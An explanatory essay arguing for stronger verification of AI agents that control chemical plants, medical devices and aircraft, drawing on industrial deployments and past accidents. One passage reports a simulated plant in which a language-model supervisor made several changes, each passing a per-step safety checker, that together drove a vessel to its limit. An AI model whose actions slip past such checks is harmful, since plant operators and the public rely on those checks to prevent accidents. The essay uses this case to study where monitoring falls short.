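# AI Agents in Chemical Plants, Medical Procedures and Aircraft: The Case for Reliable Verification

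## AI agents that act on the physical world, and the argument for verifying them

An AI agent is software that uses a learned model to choose actions and carries them out with little or no step-by-step human instruction. Familiar agents do digital work, such as writing code, searching documents and answering customers. Others operate physical equipment, such as a valve, an infusion pump, a surgical arm or a rudder. They do this through actuators, the devices that turn a command into a physical effect. Engineers use the term "operational technology" for computing that controls equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, puts risk to human life first among the differences between operational technology and ordinary information technology.

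How much evidence of safe behaviour people should demand before giving an agent control of such equipment, and what kind, depends on what the agent connects to and who can stop it.

### A control loop

The first example is a chemical reactor that has to stay at a steady temperature. In *Chemical Reactor Temperature Control Example*, a page from an online instrumentation textbook, the reactor sits inside a steam-heated jacket. A sensor near the bottom of the vessel measures the temperature and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares it with the set point, or target temperature, and signals a valve on the steam line. The valve is the actuator, and the reactor with its contents is the process. A change in the steam changes the temperature, the sensor measures the new temperature, and the cycle repeats.

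Suppose the set point is 80 °C and the controller follows this rule:

valve opening (%) = 40 + 5 × (80 − measured temperature)

At 80 °C the valve is 40% open. If warmer feed raises the reactor to 82 °C, the rule closes the valve to 30%, so less steam reaches the jacket and the vessel cools. Industrial controllers usually add an integral term, which grows while the error lasts and so removes any steady offset. The direction of the response matters as much as its size. If an engineer configured this controller backwards, a warm reactor would get more steam, which would heat it further and open the valve wider.

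Control loops can also be stacked, so that one controller sets the target for another. This is called cascade control, and it is the most common strategy for vessel temperature according to ISA Interchange, the blog of the International Society of Automation. The vessel's controller sends a set point to a second, faster controller, which controls the jacket by adjusting the hot and cold fluids. Changing the vessel's target temperature therefore moves a valve without anyone making a further decision.

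### Three places for an agent

A learned controller replaces the formula with a model, often a neural network, that engineers train to map sensor readings directly to actuator commands. The training often takes place in simulation. An engineer can work out what the rule above does at 95 °C by reading it, but can't do the same by reading a network's thousands of parameters. The network's output goes straight to the valve on every cycle.

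In halfway arrangements, the learned part retunes the formula's numbers or switches between several controllers. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, rank these on five levels, from a fixed control law to software that redesigns the controller and its objectives while the system runs. They find that giving the agent more of this freedom adds ways for the loop's behaviour to shift over time, including when the agent switches strategies or takes time to decide.

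An agent built on a large language model usually supervises a plant's ordinary controller. It reads a summary of the plant's state and changes the controller's targets, called set points, for example from 80 °C to 76 °C. The controller then adjusts the plant to meet them. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, tested this on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant long used as a test bed by control engineers. The model could change nine set points, switch on ready-made control loops, start one of four procedures that engineers had audited, do nothing, or order a shutdown. It could not command a valve. For each proposed change to a set point or a loop, a checking program simulated the next six hours with and without the change. It blocked changes that would trigger an emergency stop or reduce the safety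 margin on pressure or temperature too much.

The basic controllers alone had an emergency stop in 15 of 39 two-day runs. With Claude Sonnet-5 supervising them on its high reasoning setting, there were no emergency stops in 39 runs. A conventional advanced control scheme also had no emergency stops and made about 12% more product, so the language model was not essential here.

The failures show that an agent above the loop, which can only change targets, can still drive a plant to its limits. Alhazmi tested four model configurations in 156 runs, three of which ended in an emergency stop. In one of these, GLM-5.2 met a disturbance that the basic controllers would have handled on their own. It made five changes, each acceptable to the checking program, that together drained a downstream vessel to its low-level limit. The program checked each change separately over six hours, but the problem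 took more than twelve hours to develop. This happened even though Alhazmi had given the program exact knowledge of the plant's state and the disturbance, which no real plant offers. An emergency stop is a protective measure, not an accident, and in a real plant a separate safety instrumented system would trigger it.

CISA and ASD's ACSC, cybersecurity bodies of the US and Australian governments, advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. They wrote this guidance with seven partner agencies.

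Finally, an agent can advise a human operator. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026) gives the example of an agent that monitors equipment and finds that failures correlate with the number of operating cycles rather than elapsed time. It recommends scheduling maintenance by cycles, and an operator reviews the evidence and decides. The agent can affect the equipment only through the operator, but bad advice can still do damage if the operator has stopped checking it.

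### Grades of authority

An agent's position in a system does not determine its authority. The same language model, connected to the same set points, might need a human's approval for every change or for none. Graded scales of authority are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for remote operation under the sea.

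*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), grades what an agent can do separately from what its owner allows it to do, with five levels for each. The distinction comes from companies, where an employee may be able to do a job and still need a signature first. This section groups the permission levels into three grades, above a tool that runs only when someone calls it.

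- **Advising.** The agent recommends and a human carries out every action.
- **Acting with approval.** The agent carries out steps itself, under supervision. On the ExxonMobil scale each step must have a human's approval, or be reversible, or come with some means of limiting the harm.
- **Acting alone.** Humans set goals and limits in advance and do not approve individual steps. At the top of the scale they set only policies.

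Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay below the level at which an agent acts alone. Much of the case for verification rests on a contrast they draw between reversible and irreversible actions. If a coding agent commits a change to a shared repository, a programmer can restore the earlier version, but the commands an agent sends to a chemical process can't be undone. Requiring a human to approve those commands would not make them reversible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the need for approval as a design choice and reversibility as a property of the action itself.

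Aviation and surgery have their own scales, which don't match this one exactly. The scale from EASA (2026), Europe's aviation safety regulator, runs from information tools with no link to decisions (Level 0), through assistance (Level 1) and cooperation under human oversight (Level 2), to advanced automation with limited or no human intervention in real time (Level 3). EASA's draft guidance of June 2026 considers Level 3 operations in which the human is remote or absent. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) devised a scale that begins with a machine that gives no advice and is under the surgeon's complete control.

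A machine can also have high authority without a learned model. *Surgery 4.0* describes laser eye surgery as a procedure in which the surgeon sets the parameters and then supervises while the laser carries out a programmed sequence. The laser acts with great independence, but it falls outside the definition of an AI agent because no learned model chooses its actions.

Whether the middle grade is a safe compromise depends a good deal on speed. NIST gives control-loop cycle times ranging from milliseconds to minutes. In Alhazmi's simulation, the ordinary controllers update every 36 seconds, or 4,800 times in a two-day run, while the language model makes at most 12 decisions. An operator could carefully review 12 decisions but not 4,800. In practice, then, a learned controller inside a loop acts alone, and a human approves only switching it on.

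Even at a slower pace, people can start approving actions out of habit. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists preventing "meaningless approvals" among the open problems for agents that ask before they act. EASA likewise holds that a human in the loop needs a workable role, which includes training, alerts and a way to override the system and recover.

### Testing, verification, validation, assurance and certification

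People use these five words loosely, sometimes as synonyms, but the argument for verification depends on keeping them distinct. For example, an infusion pump might deliver a painkiller into a patient's vein, with a learned controller that adjusts the flow to the patient's condition. The designers' one rule is that the pump must never deliver more than 10 millilitres in any 60 minutes. That rule is a specification, a precise statement of what the system must always or never do.

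Testing means running the pump on chosen cases and checking the results. Engineers might simulate a thousand patients and never see the hourly total pass 10 millilitres. But if the software resets its tally at the start of each hour, a patient could receive 10 millilitres between 1:50 and 2:00 and another 10 between 2:00 and 2:10. The patient would get 20 millilitres in twenty minutes, while the tally never showed more than 10. The tests catch this only if one of the simulated patients happens to need a lot of painkiller on both sides of the hour.

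Verification means showing that the pump meets the rule as written. Testing is one way to gather evidence for that, and inspecting the code is another. Formal verification is the most demanding: a mathematical proof that a model of the system satisfies a precise property in every case the model covers. For the pump, the property would be:

for every moment t, the volume delivered between (t − 60 minutes) and t ≤ 10 ml

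An attempt to prove this would fail at the clock-hour tally, because the proof has to cover every patient, including the one at 1:50. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the general form of such a theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Here ψ is the dose rule, and φ would include the assumption that the pump measures its flow correctly.

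Validation means showing that the rule is the right one for real use. If a pharmacy supplies the painkiller at double strength, the pump can keep to its 10-millilitre limit and still deliver twice the intended dose. The software has no bug, but the designers limited the volume when they should have limited the amount of drug. Russell and colleagues use the question "Did I build the system right?" for verification and "Did I build the right system?" for validity, their term for validation.

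Assurance is justified confidence that the pump is safe enough for a stated use, backed by evidence others can inspect. It draws on all of the above, the reasons for choosing the rule, and a description of the operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the pump is meant to work and for which the evidence holds. For example, a pump with ample evidence for adults on a hospital ward might have none for newborns.

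Certification is a decision by an authorized body, which examines the evidence and declares that it meets a set of requirements. The certificate adds no new facts about the pump, and a pump with the clock-hour fault could be certified if every examiner missed it.

Informal testing here means trying an agent on a sample of tasks and judging that it does well enough, without a written specification, a stated operational domain or a maximum acceptable failure rate.

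### The argument in five premises

Russell and colleagues gave an early statement of the view that AI systems in safety-critical situations should be verifiable where possible, with self-driving cars as their example. They also cited a warning by Weld and Etzioni that society will reject autonomous agents unless someone finds a credible way to make them safe. Spelled out for agents that control plants, medical devices and aircraft, the argument has five premises:

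1. AI agents are gaining control of dangerous equipment.
2. When they fail there, the harm can be grave and irreversible.
3. Informal testing cannot show that such failures are rare enough.
4. Stronger methods, including mathematical proof, can supply part of the evidence that is missing.
5. That extra evidence is worth what it costs.

If all five hold, an agent that can move a valve or a rudder needs stronger evidence behind it than an agent that drafts emails. This does not mean that every agent needs a proof, or that a proof is sufficient for any of them. EASA similarly asks for assurance effort in proportion to the safety risk and to how heavily people rely on the system.

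Someone might accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion because they think proofs about learned systems cover too little of the real world, or that the money would save more lives elsewhere. Someone else might doubt the first premise because they think too few agents have real control over dangerous equipment to worry about yet. Since any one premise could be wrong on its own, the following sections examine each separately, beginning with what AI agents control today.

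## What AI agents control today in plants, operating theatres and aircraft

A learned controller has operated two valves at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, since early 2022. Nearly all public information about it comes from its supplier and the company that uses it. The same is true of most news about AI agents in plants, so it helps to distinguish measured results from expected ones.

### Two valves on a distillation column

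The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates substances by their boiling points, which in this case are close together. Operators must keep the liquid level in the column steady, because swings can spoil the product. They also want to heat the column with as much waste heat and as little fresh steam as possible. Rain or snow can upset the balance by suddenly changing the outside temperature.

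Operators were adjusting the two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), a trade magazine article. The plant's staff had tried to automate the job with ordinary control formulas and with advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model of the process to set targets for those formulas, but neither worked well enough.

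Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, automated the job with an algorithm called FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), which it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. FKDPP uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, gets a score for the results, and gradually favours those that score well. Trial and error on a live column would be dangerous, so engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the controller there.

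Moving the controller from the simulator to the valves took most of an 18-month project. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers first compared the controller with past operating data to check whether it was stable and how it handled problems. They then compared it with live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers found its behaviour hard to explain, or couldn't see a clear energy saving, they retrained it. For six months the controller only proposed valve settings, which operators reviewed and typed in if they accepted them.

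It then ran the valves itself for 35 days (840 hours), from January 17 to February 21, 2022. Nobody had to take over and the column made no off-specification product, but 840 hours is too short to reveal a failure that happens once in several years. Fixed rules limited the controller's commands. The plant's existing alarms stayed active, as did its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. Operators could also switch the controller off. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking if they could stop the AI because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

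The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for most of a year. ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the business from the chemical company JSR, then formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller kept operation stable while outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and used 40% less steam than manual control. That figure covers only the steam used to control this column's level, not the whole plant's steam. Yoshiro Sakura, an ENEOS manager, told a Yokogawa customer conference that by 2026 the controller had run for more than four years without a problem caused by the model. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage of the conference.

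Yokogawa's accounts differ on which controller produced this record. Its 2023 announcement presents as a strength that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. But according to its later customer story, a new, more stable version started work in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day trial. If the customer story is right, the trial and the following year tested different controllers. Anyone using those hours as safety evidence would need to know how many of them came from the version now controlling the valves.

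The plant's staff said they hadn't worried about letting AI run the column, because the plant has safety instrumentation and they could always stop the AI and return to normal operation. As Sakura put it, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". This is good engineering practice, but it means that the four uneventful years are evidence of how the controller performs with its limits, interlocks and operators, and weaker evidence of how it would behave without them.

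### Honeywell's agents at Ruwais

The American company Honeywell is attempting something broader but has published much less about it. In January 2026 Borouge, a petrochemical producer, announced that the two companies had completed a proof of concept for autonomous operations in live production at its Ruwais site in Abu Dhabi. Based on the results, *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) projects up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and operating costs up to 15% lower.

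Honeywell (2026) introduced the product, Experion Cognition, in June and planned to start selling it in the third quarter. The only measured performance figure in the launch announcement is that the software made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarm incidents in "multiple pilots". Honeywell did not say whether Ruwais was one of them. *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (Ford, 2026), written for Honeywell, gives a similar figure of up to 10 minutes for a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, where the software warned operators and left the response to them. Ten minutes' notice is useful in a control room, but it is not evidence of what happens when an agent makes the correction itself.

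Ford writes that the agent at Ruwais identified and corrected abnormal situations with minimal oversight, and ranks the pilot project as the furthest move so far from informing an operator towards running a closed loop. But neither Ford's article nor either company's announcement states how long the agent ran, which equipment it could adjust, how many situations it handled, or how operators would have taken over. Without those details, an outsider can't compare Ruwais with Yokkaichi, where the controller operated only two valves.

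In Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026), Honeywell's Colin Hams describes three kinds of agent in the product. One looks for faulty sensors, including those that freeze or drift while their readings still look normal. Another uses machine learning on historical data to find unusual patterns across the process. The third follows fixed rules. A small language model also translates the plant's written procedures into automated instructions, but it does this in advance, and the plant's own experts check every one before operators can use it. Hams says the product doesn't generate instructions during an incident because AI can hallucinate.

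The system can also act in a closed loop, for instance by replacing the reading from a drifting sensor with a calculated value. The replacement affects the equipment because a controller acts on the readings it receives. In the reactor whose steam valve opens to 40 + 5 × (80 − temperature) percent, the valve should be 30% open when the true temperature is 82 °C. If an agent wrongly decided that the sensor had drifted and substituted 78 °C, the valve would open to 50% and heat a vessel that was already too warm, even though the agent had never sent the valve a command. An inventory of what agents control therefore has to include the measurements they can overwrite.

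### Agents for operators and engineers

Other suppliers have stopped short of closed-loop control. In July 2026 the automation company Emerson (2026) announced five agents for power and water plants, with 28 more planned. The agents act only with human approval. If a steam turbine's start-up sequence stalls, for example, one of them can work out why and recommend a fix to the operator.

The agents that Emerson announced in December are further from the equipment. *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software* (Cassels, 2026) reports that the company is adding them to Aspen HYSYS, which engineers use to simulate chemical processes, and Unified PIMS, a production planning program. A mistake by one of these agents would affect a valve only if an engineer or planner acted on it.

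In November, Siemens (2026) launched an agent that also works for engineers, but on the control logic itself. It explains and checks the existing logic of a plant's control system and builds new control modules from engineering data. The agent never runs the plant itself, but a module it builds could control part of one for years. An engineer might review that module once, and if the review missed a mistake, the control system would repeat it on every cycle.

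### Language models at the controls

Researchers have gone further than the suppliers in letting language models choose control actions, though on much smaller equipment. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) reports two experiments run at Imperial College London.

In the first experiment, on fault recovery, they generated random maps of operating states, with arrows for the permitted moves between them, and asked a model to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation. A checking program rejected any route that used a forbidden move and prompted the model to try again, up to five times. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its smaller version GPT-4o mini found a valid route in every map. A small open model, Llama 3.2, found one in only 30% of the largest maps, often because it proposed routes it had just been told to avoid. The maps were abstract puzzles, not drawn from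 plant data, alarm records or interlocks, and a textbook search algorithm solves such puzzles perfectly every time. In a real plant, the hard part is often working out which state the plant is in and which moves are still safe, but the experiment gave the models this information.

The second experiment used two small laboratory heaters, with a fan blowing on one to imitate a fault. GPT-3.5 had to hold their average temperature at a target by setting the power of each heater. Its average error was about 35% larger than that of a standard control formula on the real heaters, and nearly three times as large in a simulation. The model took 34 seconds on average to reach a decision, and once took 73. Meanwhile the real heaters kept running on the previous command, so each decision was based on out-of-date temperatures. In the simulation, the researchers could pause the heaters while the model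 worked.

Some of the mistakes were in elementary physics. In one case, a model gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter. In another, it left out heat losses, which made its temperature forecast too high.

These are old models, and newer ones do better in more suitable jobs, such as supervising the ordinary controllers in Alhazmi's simulated plant. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that language models might start in real plants as advisers on non-critical matters before anyone gives them closed-loop authority. Xia (2026) built several prototypes that plan and carry out production tasks through a digital model of the equipment, and concluded in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* that humans still need to intervene in safety-critical conditions.

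### Operating theatres and insulin pumps

SRT-H, presented in July 2025 by a team led from Johns Hopkins University, is probably the learned system that has come closest to performing surgery alone. It carried out a 17-step phase of gallbladder removal, placing clips on the duct and artery that connect the organ to the body and then cutting between them. It was trained by imitation learning, using recordings of people performing these steps on pig organs. One neural network takes in the camera images and gives the next step as an instruction in words, such as to grip the duct or move an arm left. A second network turns the instruction into movements of the robot's arms. If a grip fails, the first network can issue a correction.

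The team tested the system on eight gallbladders it had not seen in training. It completed every step on all eight without human help, though more slowly than a surgeon, and had almost total control during those steps. But the organs came from dead pigs, so they did not bleed or move with breathing, and a wrong cut would only have ruined a specimen. The result shows that a learned system can do the task under good conditions, but it provides little evidence about how such a system would handle the complications that make surgeons hard to replace.

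Surgical robots already in hospitals are far less autonomous. Lee and colleagues graded the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared and found that 86% were at the lowest level of autonomy, under the surgeon's complete control.

The medical machine that most often acts alone is the automated insulin system, which hundreds of thousands of people with type 1 diabetes wear. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a program adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump. The patient doesn't approve each change, even though too much insulin can kill. In a six-month randomized trial published in 2019, users of one such system raised the share of time their glucose was in the target range from 61% to 71%, while a comparison group stayed at 59%.

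Most of these programs, however, are conventional controllers. The one in that trial uses a mathematical model to forecast glucose half an hour ahead, then raises, lowers or suspends insulin by fixed rules. Some systems learn, but only in the narrow sense that they adjust a few settings to the individual patient over time. If the sensor signal disappears, the pump typically returns to a preset rate. Patients usually still have to enter their meals, because insulin delivered under the skin acts too slowly to catch up once a large meal has raised their glucose.

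### Aircraft

Aviation has a similar split between an emergency system that follows fixed rules and a test aircraft that learned systems have flown. Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first certified in 2020, lands a small aircraft when the pilot can't. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically. It picks an airport based on the weather, the runway and the remaining fuel, makes radio announcements, flies the approach, lands, brakes and stops the engine. No human approves these steps, but a pilot who recovers can switch the system off. Autoland is not an AI agent in the sense used here because engineers wrote its decision rules in advance.

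Autoland's first use in a real emergency came on December 20, 2025, in Colorado. A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, and Autoland switched itself on. It landed the aircraft at an airport near Denver. The aircraft's operator said that the pilots had put on oxygen masks, were able to fly, and chose to leave the system in control. The pilots could therefore have taken over, whereas the system's designers assume that no one on board can.

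The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force has modified so that experimental software can fly it. Agents trained by reinforcement learning flew it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, in a programme run by the defence research agency DARPA. The last of these flights included simulated dogfights, one of the most demanding kinds of flying, against a crewed F-16 at close range and high speed. Safety pilots on board could take over at any time, and DARPA reported that they did not have to during the dogfights.

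Over the same 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Revising the software this quickly did much to make the programme productive, and it is acceptable in a test aircraft with safety pilots. But the flights are therefore hard to combine as evidence for any one version of the software. The same difficulty arose at Yokkaichi on a smaller scale.

### How much authority has moved

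These cases support the sceptical view that the urgency is overstated. Insulin pumps, autopilots and plant controllers take actions every day that could kill someone, without a person approving each one, but conventional rules run nearly all of these machines. The learned systems have been used on one distillation column, in a pilot project with few published details, on dead organs and in a test aircraft. Yokogawa called its column a world first in 2022 and again in 2023, which it could not have done if learned controllers were common. Even Hams, whose job is to sell the next generation of these systems, says that industrial process control is "in the very early adoption stages" with AI.

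The sceptic is right about the present. The rate of change is harder to judge, because suppliers announce products and pilot projects, while the measure that matters is the number of valves and set points learned systems can move. By that measure, the controller's role at Yokkaichi has grown slowly. It went from advice to control to formal adoption in under two years, but no published source reports it controlling more than the same two valves. The plant's staff would like to use it on the next stage of production, polymerization, which they expect to be difficult.

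Honeywell has moved faster. Control Global's *Honeywell offers virtual angels for your shoulder* (2025) describes an assistant, demonstrated in November 2025, that asked users to confirm the action they wanted. Seven months later, the company was launching a product that can make some decisions automatically. The two were not strictly successive stages, since the Ruwais trials had also begun in 2025. Ford expects that AI may soon be capable of taking more responsibility than companies will give it. If so, the limit on AI's role is how far companies trust it, and competition or a run of good results could change that quickly.

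Forecasts of how quickly industrial autonomy will advance deserve some caution. In a 2021 Yokogawa survey of 534 manufacturing decision-makers, 42% expected AI for process optimization to have a significant impact on industrial autonomy within three years. Five years later, the industry is still at the beginning, in Hams's words.

The case for acting early depends less on the number of agents than on whether operators will still be able to take over from them. Every plant described here relies on such an operator as part of its last resort, and suppliers are selling agents partly because these operators are retiring. Hams cites a projection that about 40% of the industrial workforce will retire within a decade, and Honeywell promises that its agents will let less experienced people run plants and give each operator a wider scope. At Yokkaichi, taking over from the controller means adjusting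 two valves by hand every 15 minutes, which operators did routinely in 2021. After more than four years of automatic control, fewer of them will have had the practice, and the plant will depend more on the controller being right.

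## What makes a failure high-stakes

A wrong valve setting at Yokkaichi can spoil some butadiene, while an equally small mistake on other equipment can kill people. Most of the difference is due to four properties of the failure: severity, irreversibility, speed and common cause.

Severity is how much harm a failure does, in deaths, injuries or money. Irreversibility is whether the harm is permanent. The two often go together, but a bank can lose millions to a mistaken transfer and get the money back the next day, while a slip with a surgical tool can permanently blind a patient in one eye.

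Speed compares the time before harm occurs with the time that people or protective equipment need to prevent it:

time to spare = time from wrong action to harm − (time to notice + time to act)

A failure can cause harm before people notice it. This can happen even in a slow process, because people may also be slow to notice.

In a common-cause failure, one fault makes several things fail. A tired operator makes a mistake at one plant, but a supplier can install the same model at a thousand plants, and every copy may make the same mistake under the same conditions. A backup with the same fault gives no protection against it.

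Three well-documented accidents show how these properties combine. None of them involved machine learning.

### Texas City, 2005

On March 23, 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. According to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the official inquiry by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the explosions and fires began with an overfilled distillation tower. Operators restarting the tower after maintenance pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours while the outlet valve stayed shut, partly because two of them had understood a spoken instruction differently.

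The tower was 170 feet tall, but its level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. The gauge was also calibrated for the wrong liquid density, and its reading fell as the tower heated up. The operators expected the level to drop during heating, so the reading looked right to them. At 1:04 p.m. the gauge showed 7.9 feet of liquid, but the true level was 158 feet.

Other instruments could have exposed the error, but worn parts had jammed a separate high-level alarm, and the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for years. The control system displayed the flow into the unit and the flow out of it on separate screens. The outflow reading was also wrong, showing about 4,100 barrels a day leaving the tower when the true figure was probably zero.

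The operators began to open the outlet valve at 12:42, and liquid started flowing out at 12:59. The hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed, so the contents expanded and the level kept rising even as the quantity in the tower began to fall. At 1:14 liquid spilled over the top, and the pressure opened three relief valves, which discharged into an old vent system that was open to the air. Liquid shot out of the system's stack and evaporated into a cloud, which exploded at 1:20, probably ignited by an idling truck. The operators had no time to sound the emergency alarm.

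They had had more than three hours to prevent the accident, but for most of that time their instruments gave them no reason to act. Once the relief valves opened, they had about six minutes. The number of deaths depended on where BP had placed contractors' trailers, which no instrument on the tower measured. The closest was 121 feet from the vent system, and everyone who died was in or near the trailers.

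Poor maintenance had disabled the gauge, the alarm and the sight glass, although they had looked like separate safeguards. An earlier safety review had ruled out an overfill, citing the gauge and its alarm.

The Texas City accident also partly supports the case for automation. The tower had no automatic shutdown for a high level, and the CSB cites an industry ranking that puts procedures carried out by people among the least reliable safeguards. Even with the faulty outflow reading, a program that subtracted outflow from inflow would have shown liquid accumulating at nearly 16,000 barrels a day. But an agent that relied on the level gauge would have done no better than the operators.

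### The Therac-25, 1985–1987

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. Hospitals in the US and Canada had eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and government records.

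The machine needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger for X-rays than for electron treatment, because a filter absorbed most of the radiation in X-ray mode. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, selected X-rays by mistake, then quickly changed the entry to electrons. One part of the program had already set up the beam for X-rays, while another part positioned the turntable for electrons. The program apparently never checked that the beam and turntable matched.

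The patient was prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. The machine then stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that it had delivered too little radiation. The operator was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later. The first overdose happened too quickly for anyone to stop it, and the misleading display made the second more likely.

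The fault appeared only when someone edited the entries quickly, as experienced operators do. Engineers from the maker, AECL, tested the machine for a day without reproducing the fault, and the hospital resumed treatments on April 7. Four days later the same fault caused another patient's fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist and the operator then worked out how to trigger the fault, and AECL reproduced it on its own machine.

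Each hospital had been judging its own cases, knowing little about those elsewhere. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL modified a switch assembly and claimed this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, although it could not confirm that the switch had caused the overdose. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later asked about a patient's burns, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused them. The hospital's physicist recalled that the safety claim was one reason the staff had ruled out an overdose.

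The software of an older model, the Therac-20, had the same fault, but it only blew fuses because separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. In the Therac-25, AECL had replaced many such hardware safeguards with software checks. AECL left programming errors out of its safety analysis, yet put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

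### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019

MCAS was a program on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. On October 29, 2018, a miscalibrated sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. AirInsight (2019) describes a recording of the flight that ends less than 12 minutes after take-off. On March 10, 2019, another false reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing 157 people.

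The 737 MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. Many other aircraft also have systems to prevent a stall. According to Code7700, a website for pilots, most of those systems compare two sensors, and if the readings disagree, they alert the pilot without moving the nose.

Boeing had also assumed, following US guidance, that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer. Boeing classed a false activation as "Major", which in aviation ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and had not examined what repeated activations would do. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes Indonesia's investigators, who concluded that the assumptions about the crew's response were incorrect and did not fit the "Major" rating. Boeing's mistake about response time therefore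 led it to underrate the severity of a false activation, and the severity rating helps determine how much protection and evidence a system needs.

MCAS was one of several causes. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the investigators listed nine contributing factors, and AVweb's *Lion Air* includes weak pilot training and maintenance among them. Training and maintenance varied between airlines, but every 737 MAX had the same MCAS design. After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the whole fleet. If one model supervised a hundred chemical plants, a serious fault in it could likewise force the owners to switch off every copy at once.

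### What carries over to AI agents

These accidents are not evidence of how often AI agents will fail, because people remember them for their bad outcomes and the systems involved were ordinary instruments and hand-written software. But a control error by an AI agent can lead to deaths in the same way. A learned controller can act on a false sensor reading just as MCAS did, and its designers can overestimate how quickly a human will take over.

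Machine learning could make some of this worse. Once the physicist in Tyler could trigger the Therac-25's fault, engineers could trace it to particular instructions in the program. A neural network's mistake may not be traceable to any particular part of the network, and retraining the network to remove the mistake can change its behaviour in other situations. But a learned system that compared many instruments could catch a false reading that a busy operator would miss.

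### A surgical navigation system with AI added

Some evidence suggests that a device that does use machine learning has caused harm, but it is much less conclusive. TruDi is a navigation system for sinus surgery that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 the company Acclarent announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi to identify parts of the anatomy and calculate a path between two points the surgeon chooses.

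Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, counted the reports about TruDi sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in the device's first three years or so on the market, before the change, and has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since. The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them allegedly after the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments.

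The reports don't show that AI caused the injuries. The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, sometimes repeat the same incident, and cannot establish blame on their own. Reuters also doesn't say how many operations there were before and after the change. If surgeons used TruDi far more often after 2021, the number of reports could have risen even if each operation was as safe as before.

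Two patients who had strokes after operations in 2022 and 2023 are suing, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One suit claims that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link.

The clearest evidence of a fault is a recall of 141 systems. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records that when surgeons used certain curettes (scraping tools) with one version of the software, the screen showed the tip in the wrong place. The FDA attributed this to a software design change and listed damage to the base of the skull among the possible results. The notice does not mention AI or any injuries that occurred. There is therefore a confirmed software fault that could injure patients, and there are reported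 injuries without a proven cause, but there is no proof that machine learning was responsible for either.

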